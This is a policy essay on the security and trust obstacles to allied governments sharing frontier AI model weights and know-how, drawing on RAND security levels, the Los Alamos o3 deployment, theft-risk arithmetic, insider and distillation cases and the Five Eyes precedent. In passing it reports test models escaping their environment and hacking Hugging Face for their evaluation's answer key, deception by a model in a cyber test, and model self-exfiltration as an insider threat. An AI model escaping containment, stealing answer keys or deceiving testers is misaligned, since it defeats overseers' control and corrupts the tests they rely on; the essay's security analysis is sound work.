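# Security and Trust Barriers to Sharing Frontier AI Models and Research among Allied States

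## What would allied governments share, and what protects it?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the best capability available at a given time. Companies in the United States build the strongest ones, Chinese companies follow, and nearly every other country uses what those companies choose to sell or publish. Some researchers and former officials want allied states to change this by building, holding or testing frontier models together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues for a partnership of middle powers, meaning states that have real AI talent, money or computing capacity but cannot sustain frontier development alone. Any such arrangement requires governments to trust one another, because one careless or disloyal partner could lose the shared technology for all of them.

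Several governments at once have wanted Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. It is very good at finding flaws in software, which helps both attackers and defenders. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, describes how Anthropic opened the model on 2 June 2026 to European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, though a US government order shut them out again for part of that month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before release, reported deceptive behaviour by the model in a cyber test in July. All these bodies used Mythos 5 on terms that Anthropic and Washington set, which is very different from having a copy of the model.

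### The file and the know-how

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model's outputs are good. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model and alter it, including by training away its developer's safeguards.

The file is small for what it contains. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but one trillion parameters is a reasonable round figure, and a computer usually stores each parameter in two bytes, or in one if the operator accepts a little lost precision:

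- 1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes
- 1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

Either version fits on a portable drive from an electronics shop, and the larger one, at two terabytes, takes about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Running it is harder, since just loading it fills the memory of about 25 Nvidia H100 chips, but plenty of organisations own that many. A thief who copies the file avoids the expense of training the model. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the leading training run of 2025 cost about $480 million in hardware and electricity, and they project $6.6 billion for 2028, though they warn that such figures are rough.

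Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge about how to train and run a model, such as which data to use in which order, which experiments failed, and how to keep thousands of chips working on one run. Even half a training recipe may save a rival months, whereas half a weights file is close to useless. A researcher can also carry the recipe out of the building in their head, leaving no record in any log. A good method remains useful for the next model, while weights lose value when a better model appears. Frontier developers protect this knowledge mainly as trade secrets and seldom patent it, as Abecassis and colleagues observe, so its value depends on people not disclosing it. According to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI has reported breaches of its internal systems aimed at details of model design.

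Sharing a model's weights also means sharing some know-how, because the recipient needs the code that describes the model's architecture to run them. But most of the know-how isn't included, and a government doesn't learn how to train the model's successor just by holding a copy.

### Five ways to share a model

Governments can share a model to very different degrees. The table runs from the least that a recipient might hold to the most.

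| What the supplier shares | What the recipient could leak | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The findings, including any weak points they describe | No, though they lose value as new models appear |
| Hosted access | The model's outputs | Yes, at once |
| Pre-release testing | Outputs, plus abilities and flaws that outsiders don't yet know about | The access, yes; what testers have learned, no |
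| A copy on a government network | The whole model | Only if the recipient cooperates |
| Joint training and custody | The whole model and much of the know-how behind it | No |

Sharing test results requires the least trust. AISI's account of Mythos 5 was useful to governments that had never used the model. But a report explaining how to bypass a model's safeguards would need far more careful handling.

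Under hosted access, the model stays on the owner's or host's computers and the user never holds the weights. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, has used a form of it for sensitive but unclassified questions. According to its *SandiaAI chat*, the laboratory set up its own instance of ChatGPT inside its own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud instead of using the ordinary corporate licence. A user can still leak text, and enough text allows distillation, which means training another model on the outputs to copy some of the original's abilities without access to its weights. The user also takes a risk, because its questions pass through someone else's computers. Abecassis and colleagues list copying sensitive data as one way a state that controls frontier models could exploit its customers.

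Pre-release testing resembles hosted access but starts earlier, often with some safeguards switched off so that testers can see what the model can do. The developer can close the account afterwards, but the testers keep what they learned. A government that ran such tests for its allies would have to answer to all of them if a model escaped. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report that in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cyber ability broke out of their environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answer key to their own evaluation. OpenAI was running those tests on its own premises.

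Once a recipient government installs its own copy of a model, the supplier no longer has technical control over it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) similarly points out that developers permanently lose control of weights they publish. A single copy secured by a government is much safer than a published file, but the supplier still depends on the recipient's good faith.

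### A copy on a government network: Los Alamos

The United States has done this with its own nuclear laboratories. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Joshua Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Vox, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff arrived in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights of the model o3 in locked metal briefcases. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) has confirmed that by late August o3 was running on Venado, on a classified network, for researchers from Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, though it has not described the briefcases. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) also confirms that its models run on Venado.

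The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. This blocks remote theft, but it also prevents OpenAI from monitoring how people use the model, repairing it or turning it off from its own offices. OpenAI's remaining influence depends on agreement and on people. When it announced the deal in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI promised selective review of the uses and advice from its researchers with security clearances. Asking for the copy of the model back would be awkward by now. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Vox that he was surprised how fast people became dependent on it.

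Isolating Venado on the secure network cut off a number of research projects that had been using the machine. CSIS warns that when frontier AI is developed next to nuclear work, a break-in aimed at commercial AI secrets could also turn up intelligence about weapons-related capabilities.

I would be a mistake to read much about alliances into this case.

The company, the laboratory, the guards and the vetting all came under one government. OpenAI was also already selling o3 to the public. If the briefcases had gone to a laboratory in Britain or Japan, the delivery would have been an export, and the people receiving it would have held clearances issued by another government.

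### Rules that governments wrote for documents

Fences and guards protect a copy of a model on a classified network, and so do rules that governments developed for paper documents. A government classifies information by how much damage it judges disclosure would do, and the classification level determines who may see the information and which networks may hold it. A security clearance is a government's decision, after vetting, that a person may see classified information up to a given level, but the need-to-know rule limits each person to what their job requires. Under originator control, a state that receives material from another state may not pass it to a third party without the supplier's consent. If the United States gave the United Kingdom a model on those terms, the United Kingdom could not share it with Japan unless the United States agreed.

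Need-to-know works well when information comes in separate pieces. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes Terrier, an AI tool that searches more than two million documents on its classified network. One obstacle was making sure that users had the clearance and the need-to-know for particular files. The builders could solve this because the documents stay separate, so the software can show one and withhold another. A model's weights can't be divided this way. If somebody trained a model on those documents, traces of secret and harmless pages would be mixed together in the same numbers, and nobody could give a colleague only the part that matched their clearance.

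The rules also cover only what a government has classified. The weights of o3 began as a company's commercial property, and OpenAI secures the original itself. Even if an ally protected its own copy perfectly, the weights could still leak from another copy.

### Training together, and the Blueprint

Joint training and custody, the last row of the table, has no direct precedent at the frontier, but some early work exists. GENCI, France's national computing agency, and the University of Bristol are working on federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and sends out only adjustments to the weights. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites this as evidence that governments can cooperate without moving sensitive data abroad. That seems right for data, but in the usual form of the method every site receives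 a working copy of the model to train, so the weights are still shared. Distributed training, a related set of techniques, lets data centres in several countries work on one training run, though Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that nobody has yet shown the newer versions working at the scale of the largest frontier models.

The Blueprint, which 29 researchers and policy specialists published in November 2025, proposes going as far as this step. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a state that adopts American or Chinese systems comes to depend on a supplier that can restrict the service, keep the best capabilities for itself or worsen the terms of trade. If the state holds back to avoid this, it falls behind others in productivity, science and military operations. They see freely published models as only a partial solution, because frontier states will probably stop the release of models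 that they consider dangerous. Backing a national champion in each country would mean paying for the same infrastructure several times over.

They propose that countries pool the training of models, because training costs the same however many countries share the result, while the cost of using a model grows with the number of users. It is doubtful whether there is enough to pool. Their own figures for October 2025 put the computing power of the G7 countries other than the United States at the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips, against 1,079,000 for the United States. They answer that five planned European "gigafactories" would each add more than 100,000 chips by 2027, and that the French company Mistral and China's DeepSeek came near the frontier on less money. The gigafactories' chips would still be largely American. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from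 or work in countries other than the United States and China, but this count includes people who left for American laboratories years ago and may not want to return.

The partnership would have fewer core facilities than member states, to bring enough talented people together in one place, but would spread computing more widely. Membership would be tiered, from founding members to research partners. (Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, has instead proposed an allied partnership under American leadership.) Abecassis and colleagues let the founders decide how members would receive the finished model, a choice that matters a great deal for security. Under hosted access, a central body would run the model and members would log in to use it. Licensing could put a copy in every member state, and open release would make the model available to everyone, including China.

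The memo says very little about guarding the model. It notes that the most advanced closed models have reportedly crossed thresholds that call for strong protection of the weights, and that a foreign computing provider could tamper with a model or cut off the service. It proposes that the agreement cover industrial secrets that members develop together, and that the membership tiers take account of national security risks. It doesn't specify what class of attacker the partnership's defences should withstand, though the research institute RAND has a five-level scale for this. Nor does it say who would vet the staff, whether a South Korean clearance would admit a researcher to a French facility, or what a departing member would have to give back. A short memo written to persuade governments could hardly cover all this, but the 2026 restatement by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who contributed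 to the memo, doesn't address these questions either.

Two features of the design make the omission serious. First, the plan to "call home" leading researchers would fill the core facilities with people who know their former employers' secrets and whom several governments would each want to vet. Second, Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members regularly share research findings. If that includes the research partners in the outer tier, those partners will hold algorithmic secrets without having had access to the weights.

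## Does giving several governments a copy multiply the risk of theft?

Each additional copy of a model gives thieves another place to steal it from. How much this adds to the risk depends mainly on whether the holders share the same weaknesses and on how secure the model already was at the company that built it. It also depends on the thief, since a site that could keep out a criminal gang might not keep out an intelligence service.

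### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for AI model security comes from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They listed the ways a thief might obtain a weights file, such as bribing an employee, breaking into the building or tampering with hardware before delivery, and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, gives the total as 38 "attack vectors".

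The report then defines five security levels by the attacker that each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 professional criminals looking for easy targets. SL3 should withstand organised crime groups and disloyal insiders, and SL4 the routine operations of leading intelligence services. SL5 should withstand those services' top-priority operations, which might involve 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Because attackers choose their route, a site is only as secure as its worst-defended route. For example, a computer with no internet connection falls far short of SL4 if the people who run it are easy to bribe.

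Allies could implement every measure listed for SL5, the top of the scale, and still not know whether they could stop a top-priority operation. A system counts as SL5 if it could "plausibly" stop one, and the experts whom Nevo and colleagues consulted disagreed about what that would take. According to a passage quoted in the essay *Implications of the AI security gap*, some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder such an operation.

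### Where protection stands in 2026

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025, is trying to turn the highest level into something a company could build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft, intended to let frontier laboratories reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch to it within six months of deciding to. It adds requirements in ten families of controls to an existing US government catalogue, and concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. A government that joins a partnership in 2028 without having started construction will hold its partners back or lower their standard.

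The core of the design is the "weight enclave", a group of machines in a single building. Only machines in an enclave may handle the protected weights. They have no link to outside networks and run only code that the organisation has tested and signed. An organisation may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network, so staff have to carry weights between them on encrypted drives, much as OpenAI's staff reportedly did at Los Alamos.

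Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The draft lets each organisation choose the limit. At one megabit per second, for example, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about 185 days, instead of a few hours over a gigabit connection, so defenders would have half a year to notice the theft. Identical copies weaken this protection because a thief with a foothold in five enclaves could take a different fifth of the file from each and finish in 37 days. Allies would therefore have to set their limits together, based on the combined rate across all enclaves.

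The same rule might rule out training a model across several countries, because the sites in a distributed training run constantly exchange large updates. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible under their draft. The one alternative they suggest, which they call speculative, is to carry the updates between sites on drives once a day. They also leave open whether any long-distance link, however well encrypted, is safe from a hostile state.

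The laboratories' current level of security is harder to judge. The Task Force's timetable implies that none has reached SL5, and its contributors should know, since they include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. *Implications of the AI security gap* puts frontier companies at least several years away from even a minimal version of SL5. More encouragingly, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which applies the 2024 framework to know-how, suggests that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures that the lower levels require. I think the leading companies are probably somewhere in the middle of the scale, able to stop most criminals but not a determined intelligence service.

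### The arithmetic of several copies

Suppose that each site has a probability *p* of losing the model in a given year, so that it keeps the model safe with probability 1 − *p*. If there are *n* sites, and what happens at one has no bearing on the others, then all of them keep it safe with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one site loses it is whatever remains:

risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

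Nobody knows the true value of *p* for any site, so the inputs in this table are only illustrations.

| Who holds the model | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| One site at 5% | 5.0% |
| Five sites at 5% each | 22.6% |
| Four sites at 5% and one at 20% | 34.8% |
| One site, with a 4% shared cause and 1% of its own | 5.0% |
| Five sites, with a 4% shared cause and 1% each of their own | 8.7% |
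| A leaky original holder at 30% | 30.0% |
| The leaky holder and four sites at 5% | 43.0% |

Theft risk rises almost in proportion to the number of sites, since five equally secure and unrelated sites carry four and a half times the risk of one. One careless partner raises the total from 22.6% to 34.8%. If the other four halved their own risk to 2.5%, the total would fall only to 27.7%, whereas bringing the careless partner up to the common standard would return it to 22.6%. The four would do better to spend their money on the fifth partner's security than on their own.

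However, sites are seldom unrelated. Allies buy the same chips and run much of the same software, so one flaw in a common product could expose them all. Suppose such a shared cause has a 4% chance of leading to a theft, and each site adds a 1% risk of its own. A single site then faces a risk of 1 − 0.96 × 0.99, or about 5%, as before. Five sites together face a risk of 1 − 0.96 × 0.99⁵, or only about 8.7%, because most of the risk was already there with the first copy.

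Thiergart and colleagues want two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one behind the other, on any link between facilities, so that a thief has to defeat both. But using different designs at sites that hold the same file makes theft easier, because a thief needs to defeat only one of them. If the individual sites are equally secure either way, five sites built to one design are safer from theft than five built to different national designs. They are more exposed to sabotage, however, since a single flaw could disable them all.

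The last two rows matter most for the case against sharing. Four careful governments add 13 percentage points to the risk at a company that already has a 30% chance of losing the model. That is a real increase, but the company still accounts for more than two-thirds of the total risk. American officials who worry about theft from an ally should probably worry first about the company's own security. If the company then cuts its risk to 5%, the allies' copies account for most of the risk that remains.

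The formula also treats theft as random, although intelligence services choose their targets. A service that can mount only one major operation a year will target the site with a 20% chance of theft, so the overall risk is 20% rather than 34.8%. But four well-guarded sites may drive attackers towards the fifth and raise its *p* above any estimate made when it joined.

### One project or several

A related dispute is whether the leading Western AI efforts should merge. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the research group Forethought presents as a rough note, considers this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money for defence than any of its predecessors. Its close ties to the US government would also give it access to the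 best protection a state can offer.

But a merger would also create a more valuable target, and might provoke China into attacking harder and earlier, before the defences were ready. Merging doesn't always leave less to defend, either. If three laboratories with 100 staff each became one national project with 1,000, spies would have more people to recruit. And the government could require strong security of several companies without merging them. Forethought concludes that the net effect on theft is unclear, and that a merger would be more likely to keep the weights from weaker thieves than from China. It tentatively prefers several projects, but because it fears concentrated power, for reasons that have little to do with theft.

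Critics of the note replied that several projects can't be as secure as one, because the least secure project determines the security of the whole and every project adds people who might leak secrets. This argument applies much better to allied governments with copies of one model than to the rival companies it was aimed at. Rival companies hold different files, so a thief who robs the third-best laboratory gets the third-best model. Allied governments would all hold the same file, so a thief could get it by robbing whichever government protected it least.

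A large allied project could attract the same attacks as a single project while giving attackers as many ways in as several projects would. Its own model might be less tempting to thieves if it were less capable than the best American models.

### When the copies are in different countries

A government can order every company on its territory to meet one standard, and it can send inspectors to check. It can only ask another government to meet that standard and accept inspections, and that government may refuse to let foreigners examine its most secret networks. The supplier would then have to guess its partner's *p*.

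The weakest participant can be hard to control even inside a national programme. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* describes how China stole many of the plans for an American fighter jet whose intellectual property alone had cost the United States more than $50 billion. The hackers broke into some of the less secure companies involved and used that access to reach others. The US government had strong reasons to protect the aircraft and considerable power over the firms building it, but it would have less power over an ally's ministry and its contractors.

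Sharing between states also worsens the incentives for security. A partner that spends less on security keeps the savings, while much of the loss from a theft falls on the supplier and the other partners. A government that suspects a breach may hesitate to report it if it could lose access to the next model as a result. Breaches of Japanese networks have already made the United States warier of sharing secrets with Japan.

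The host government might also misuse the model itself, for instance after an election or a quarrel with the supplier. Chips that kept the weights encrypted and ran only approved code would offer some protection, but Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial chips fall short. Memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on security features of the separate main processor, and the commercial security designs aren't meant to withstand physical attack. A host government would have the machines in its own building and could spend as long as it liked attacking them. The supplier can avoid this problem by running the model on its own computers and giving the government access to it there.

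Governments have some advantages over companies in protecting a model. They can vet staff using records that employers can't see, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether private vetting alone is good enough for SL5. American agencies and their contractors can also use encryption equipment that the National Security Agency (NSA) certifies to a higher standard than the draft requires of companies. A defence ministry with good counter-intelligence might well guard its copy better than the developer does the original.

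Extra copies also help if the danger is destruction rather than theft. If each of five unrelated sites had a 5% chance of losing its copy to sabotage, the chance of losing all five would be about one in three million.

### Insiders: the Linwei Ding case

An employee with legitimate access can take secrets without defeating many of a company's defences. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors said that Ding copied over 500 confidential files into a private cloud account over a year, starting in May 2022. They later put the number at more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed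 to train large models. In December 2023, shortly before leaving Google, he downloaded the files to a personal computer.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that the defence argued Ding had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts but upheld the others. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of this. In his ruling he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's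 *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*), and Ding is appealing too (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

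Ding was not proven to be a Chinese agent, and the case is more worrying for a partnership if he wasn't one. If a disorganised amateur could spend a year copying files at one of the world's most technically capable companies, a trained spy could presumably do better. Prison may not deter many people either, since Ding's sentence was short and prosecutors struggled to prove a link to a state.

Ding also took know-how rather than weights, and an enclave alone would not have prevented that. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to approve any sensitive operation on the weights, but engineers need design documents for their daily work. RAND counts 44 attack vectors for algorithmic secrets and notes that someone can give away some of these secrets in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. Each government in a joint project would add people who could do this, and would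 vet them under its own rules.

The SL5 draft treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of its enclave as another kind of insider. It has no specific defences against this yet, although many of its defences against spies would help. Models escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, so allied hosts probably shouldn't wait for a later version of the draft before guarding against this.

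### Distillation: copying abilities without the file

A rival can gain much of a model's ability through distillation, without stealing anything from an enclave. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

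The firms reached the models through ordinary accounts, cloud providers and grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. When a developer blocked one route, automated systems switched to another. Some firms also checked the quality of the answers, in case the developer had begun to degrade them on purpose. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports an earlier finding by Anthropic that three of these companies held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

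The advisory is good evidence that the campaigns took place, but weaker evidence of how much they achieved. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but they infer this largely from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, which can't show how much of a finished model's ability came from the copied answers. Some dates are also imprecise. The advisory says DeepSeek was distilling Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, although Anthropic released that model only in late September of that year. A White House memo claimed less about the results. According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, the memo said that distilled models don't match the full capabilities of the originals but are cheaper to sell, and that the copying lets a company strip out the original's safeguards.

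The extra risk from giving an ally a copy depends on whether the model is already on sale. If anyone can pay to query a model, some of its abilities are already leaking, and a well-guarded copy in an allied ministry adds comparatively little risk. The risk is greater if the developer has kept the model from the public, because a theft from an ally might give a rival its first access to it.

An ally that let thousands of officials and contractors use its copy would also open a new route for distillation. The limit on outgoing data would do little to prevent it. If an average exchange runs to 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges come to about 64 gigabytes of text. At one megabit per second, that text could leave in six days, while stealing a two-terabyte file would take half a year.

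Hosts would instead have to look for suspicious patterns of use and compare what they find, because the Chinese firms spread their requests over many providers so that none would see the whole campaign. The NSA, CISA and FBI want companies, the US government and allied nations to share such information. Sharing it is easier when it comes from commercial accounts than from a classified network, where users' questions may reveal what a government is working on.

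### Stolen weights can't be recalled, but they age

A developer can't revoke stolen weights the way it can reset a stolen password. The thief's copy works as well as the original, doesn't need the developer's permission to run, and can be copied to a dozen other places before anyone notices. Training a replacement doesn't make the stolen model any less capable.

A later theft usually does less damage. If five unrelated sites each face a 5% annual chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 22.6% over one year and 54% over three. But a theft in the third year would yield a three-year-old model, and by then the thief might be able to build or download something better. The case against sharing should therefore rest on the chance of a theft while the model is still ahead, which in a fast-moving field may be closer to the one-year figure.

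Some of what a thief gains lasts longer. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after better models appear. If a government has trained its copy on classified documents, the weights may reveal secrets that stay sensitive for decades. Thiergart and colleagues are most concerned about a laboratory close to automating AI research itself. Whoever stole a model at that point could use it to develop its successor, and their advantage might grow with time.

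Because models age, suppliers can limit their losses from theft by giving allies older or weaker ones. Forethought suggests a similar approach as one way to stop a leading company from getting too far ahead, with the company made to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best. Older or weaker models would be adequate for a lot of government work, but not for an ally that wants the newest model to find flaws in its own software before an attacker does.

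## How do the Five Eyes share secrets, and does it fit AI models?

The Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, has shared very sensitive secrets for 80 years and is the obvious precedent for sharing frontier models. It centres on signals intelligence, which agencies produce by intercepting communications and breaking codes. The NSA released many of the partnership's founding papers in 2010. The arrangements they describe would work quite well for testing models and exchanging warnings, but those arrangements rely on features of intelligence that a file of model weights lacks.

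### From wartime codebreaking to UKUSA

The founders disagreed from the start about how much to share. In September 1940, while the United States was still neutral, an American general in London asked Washington whether it would exchange full information with the British. The US Army's codebreakers favoured sharing everything, including how they broke codes. Laurance Safford, who ran the Navy's codebreaking, was willing to exchange intercepted messages but not methods.

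Early in 1941, a small American team brought Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, a machine that could read Japan's main diplomatic cipher. The British told the team about their work on Germany's Enigma cipher but did not give them an Enigma machine. The two countries worked together for two years before the US Army and the British set formal terms in the BRUSA agreement of May 1943.

The American and British governments signed the peacetime agreement, now called UKUSA, on 5 March 1946. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* describes it as reaffirming the wartime cooperation. Five months later, Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, so trust in one field didn't guarantee trust in another.

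NSA dates the UKUSA agreement's extension to Canada to 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand to 1956. The three had a lesser status, set out most fully in NSA's *New UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a file that includes the text British and American officials informally agreed in October 1956. They were not parties to the agreement, but the parties would not treat them as outsiders. The United States promised to deal with Australia and New Zealand only through Britain or with British approval, and to hear Britain's views before settling anything with Canada. Each of the three had to accept the common security rules before it received anything. Australia's centre in Melbourne had British, Australian and New Zealand staff and was under British technical control.

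### How the exchange works

Unlike most arrangements between governments, the UKUSA agreement made sharing the default for signals intelligence, so an official needed a reason to withhold it. Under the 1956 text, each side would supply the other "continuously, currently, and without request" with its intercepted messages, finished intelligence and technical material.

The exceptions let even these unusually close allies withhold methods more freely than products. To withhold a product, such as a set of decrypted messages, a party needed the other's agreement. To withhold a method, it only had to notify the other party and describe what it was keeping back well enough to convey its significance. An American drafting paper released by the US Department of Defense (1945) shows that the negotiators had rearranged the text to treat products and methods separately. The nearest equivalents in AI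 are a model's outputs and the algorithmic secrets behind it.

The partner agencies told each other what they were working on and agreed which duplication to drop. Geography influenced who listened to what, though less than popular accounts of a world divided by region often suggest. A 1955 appendix rejects one-sided responsibility for major tasks as a main principle, calling it "undesirable and impracticable". Each of the two founders therefore kept the skills to carry on alone if the other stopped sharing.

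Common rules for vetting people and handling documents made this openness tolerable. NSA's *Appendix A to British-U.S. C.I. Agreement* (1946) limited the material to "indoctrinated" people, who needed it for their work and whom officials had briefed on its source. Those who produced the intelligence, and most of those who received it, had to pass special security enquiries. Each government kept a complete list of its indoctrinated people and told the other which departments they worked in and roughly how many there were. Every page carried a code word, CREAM for intelligence from decrypted messages and IVORY for intelligence that analysts inferred from patterns of traffic. The duty to keep the material secret never expired, even if a newspaper published it.

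The Five Eyes still rely heavily on markings to control who can see a document. The name "Five Eyes" comes from a stamp that restricted a document to the eyes of the five countries, and American officials use "NOFORN" to mark material that no foreigner may see. A member can therefore keep some secrets to itself and remain in the partnership.

Each side also posted a senior liaison officer to the other's country. These officers normally had unrestricted access to the sections that produced signals intelligence, except those holding material outside the exchange. The agencies could lend each other specialists, and they ran dedicated communication links with shared cipher systems. NSA's *Tabular comparison* of the 1946 and 1948 appendices also includes a commitment to standardise technical terms, layout and procedure. Allies need common formats and secure links to make good use of each other's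 reports.

The partners' commitment had limits. The 1956 UKUSA text excludes the United States and the Commonwealth from its definition of foreign countries, which keeps their communications outside the exchange. Its main articles contain no express ban on the partners spying on one another, though Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* describes UKUSA as a secret deal not to do so. Either party could also end the agreement at any time by giving notice.

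### Four times the trust failed

The worst early betrayals came from inside the British establishment. Donald Maclean, a diplomat who had spied for the Soviet Union since the 1930s, served at the embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948 and handled atomic policy there. Kim Philby, who like Maclean was a Soviet spy recruited from Cambridge University, arrived in 1949 as British intelligence's liaison with the CIA and FBI. Through his job he knew about Venona, the American project to decrypt Soviet intelligence telegrams. When Venona pointed to Maclean in 1951, Philby got a warning to him, and Maclean fled to Moscow with Guy Burgess, another Cambridge spy.

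The CIA insisted that Philby leave Washington. Under American pressure, Britain also introduced "positive vetting", in which investigators look into a person's life and associations instead of only checking existing files for damaging information. Signals intelligence sharing continued throughout, partly because the United States couldn't put all the blame on Britain. The Soviets had changed many of their most important ciphers in 1948, probably because William Weisband, who worked for the US Army's codebreakers, had told them which ones the Americans could read.

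In February 1985 New Zealand's government refused a visit by the destroyer USS Buchanan because Washington would neither confirm nor deny that the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States responded by cancelling military exercises and withholding much of its intelligence, although New Zealand had leaked nothing. Under originator control, the other partners could not pass on American material either. But New Zealand stayed in the signals intelligence network, still received reports from Australia and Britain, and opened a new satellite interception station in 1989. It also kept its anti-nuclear policy and wrote it into law. Relations improved gradually, helped by New Zealand's deployments to Afghanistan after 2001. According to an American diplomatic cable later published by WikiLeaks, intelligence ties were fully restored in August 2009, 24 years after the dispute.

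In the Canadian case, Jeffrey Delisle, a naval intelligence officer in Halifax, walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa in 2007 and offered to sell secrets. For four and a half years, at about $3,000 a month, he searched a network that carried the partners' intelligence as well as Canada's, copied text to a floppy disk, moved it to a memory stick and took it home. The FBI reportedly tipped off the Canadians, who arrested him in January 2012, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The Canadian military tightened its rules on portable storage, and Canada kept its place on the network.

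Edward Snowden, a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, took far more in 2013. A US congressional committee later estimated that he had removed about 1.5 million documents. Many belonged to the partners, and the British government said that drives seized from a courier held some 58,000 British intelligence documents. The newspapers that received Snowden's files published only a small part of them. The NSA responded by requiring two people to be present for some sensitive work on its systems and by planning to replace most of its system administrators with automation, and no partner left the alliance.

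The largest of these leaks came from an American site, although American officials sometimes treat allies as the weak point. The partnership's survival is weaker evidence of good security than it looks, because it shows that the members valued the next year's intelligence more than they regretted what they had lost. That judgement was reasonable for reports, most of which were already going out of date, but it would be harder to defend after the theft of a frontier model.

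### What carries over to models

Common security standards are the Five Eyes practice that would transfer best to AI models. The founders required entrants to accept the security rules, and they shared enough detail about who had access that each could judge the other's exposure. Governments holding copies of a model could do the same, with shared vetting requirements and a common standard for the machines that hold it. The SL5 draft could supply much of the technical part.

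Exchanging staff would also be valuable, since a liaison officer who works inside a partner's facility can see whether its guards follow the rules. The supplier would then have to guess less about how secure the partner is. But the UKUSA officers didn't see everything, and a partner could set similar limits.

Governments could also build trust gradually with AI, as the Five Eyes did with intelligence. The wartime codebreakers exchanged a great deal before they had a general agreement, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand got access partly according to their tasks. With AI, governments could begin by sharing test results, move to joint testing on hosted models, and consider sharing copies of the models only after several years without a serious breach. But AI develops so quickly that five years of building trust would cover several generations of models, and a government that needs a model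 now to defend its networks may not want to wait.

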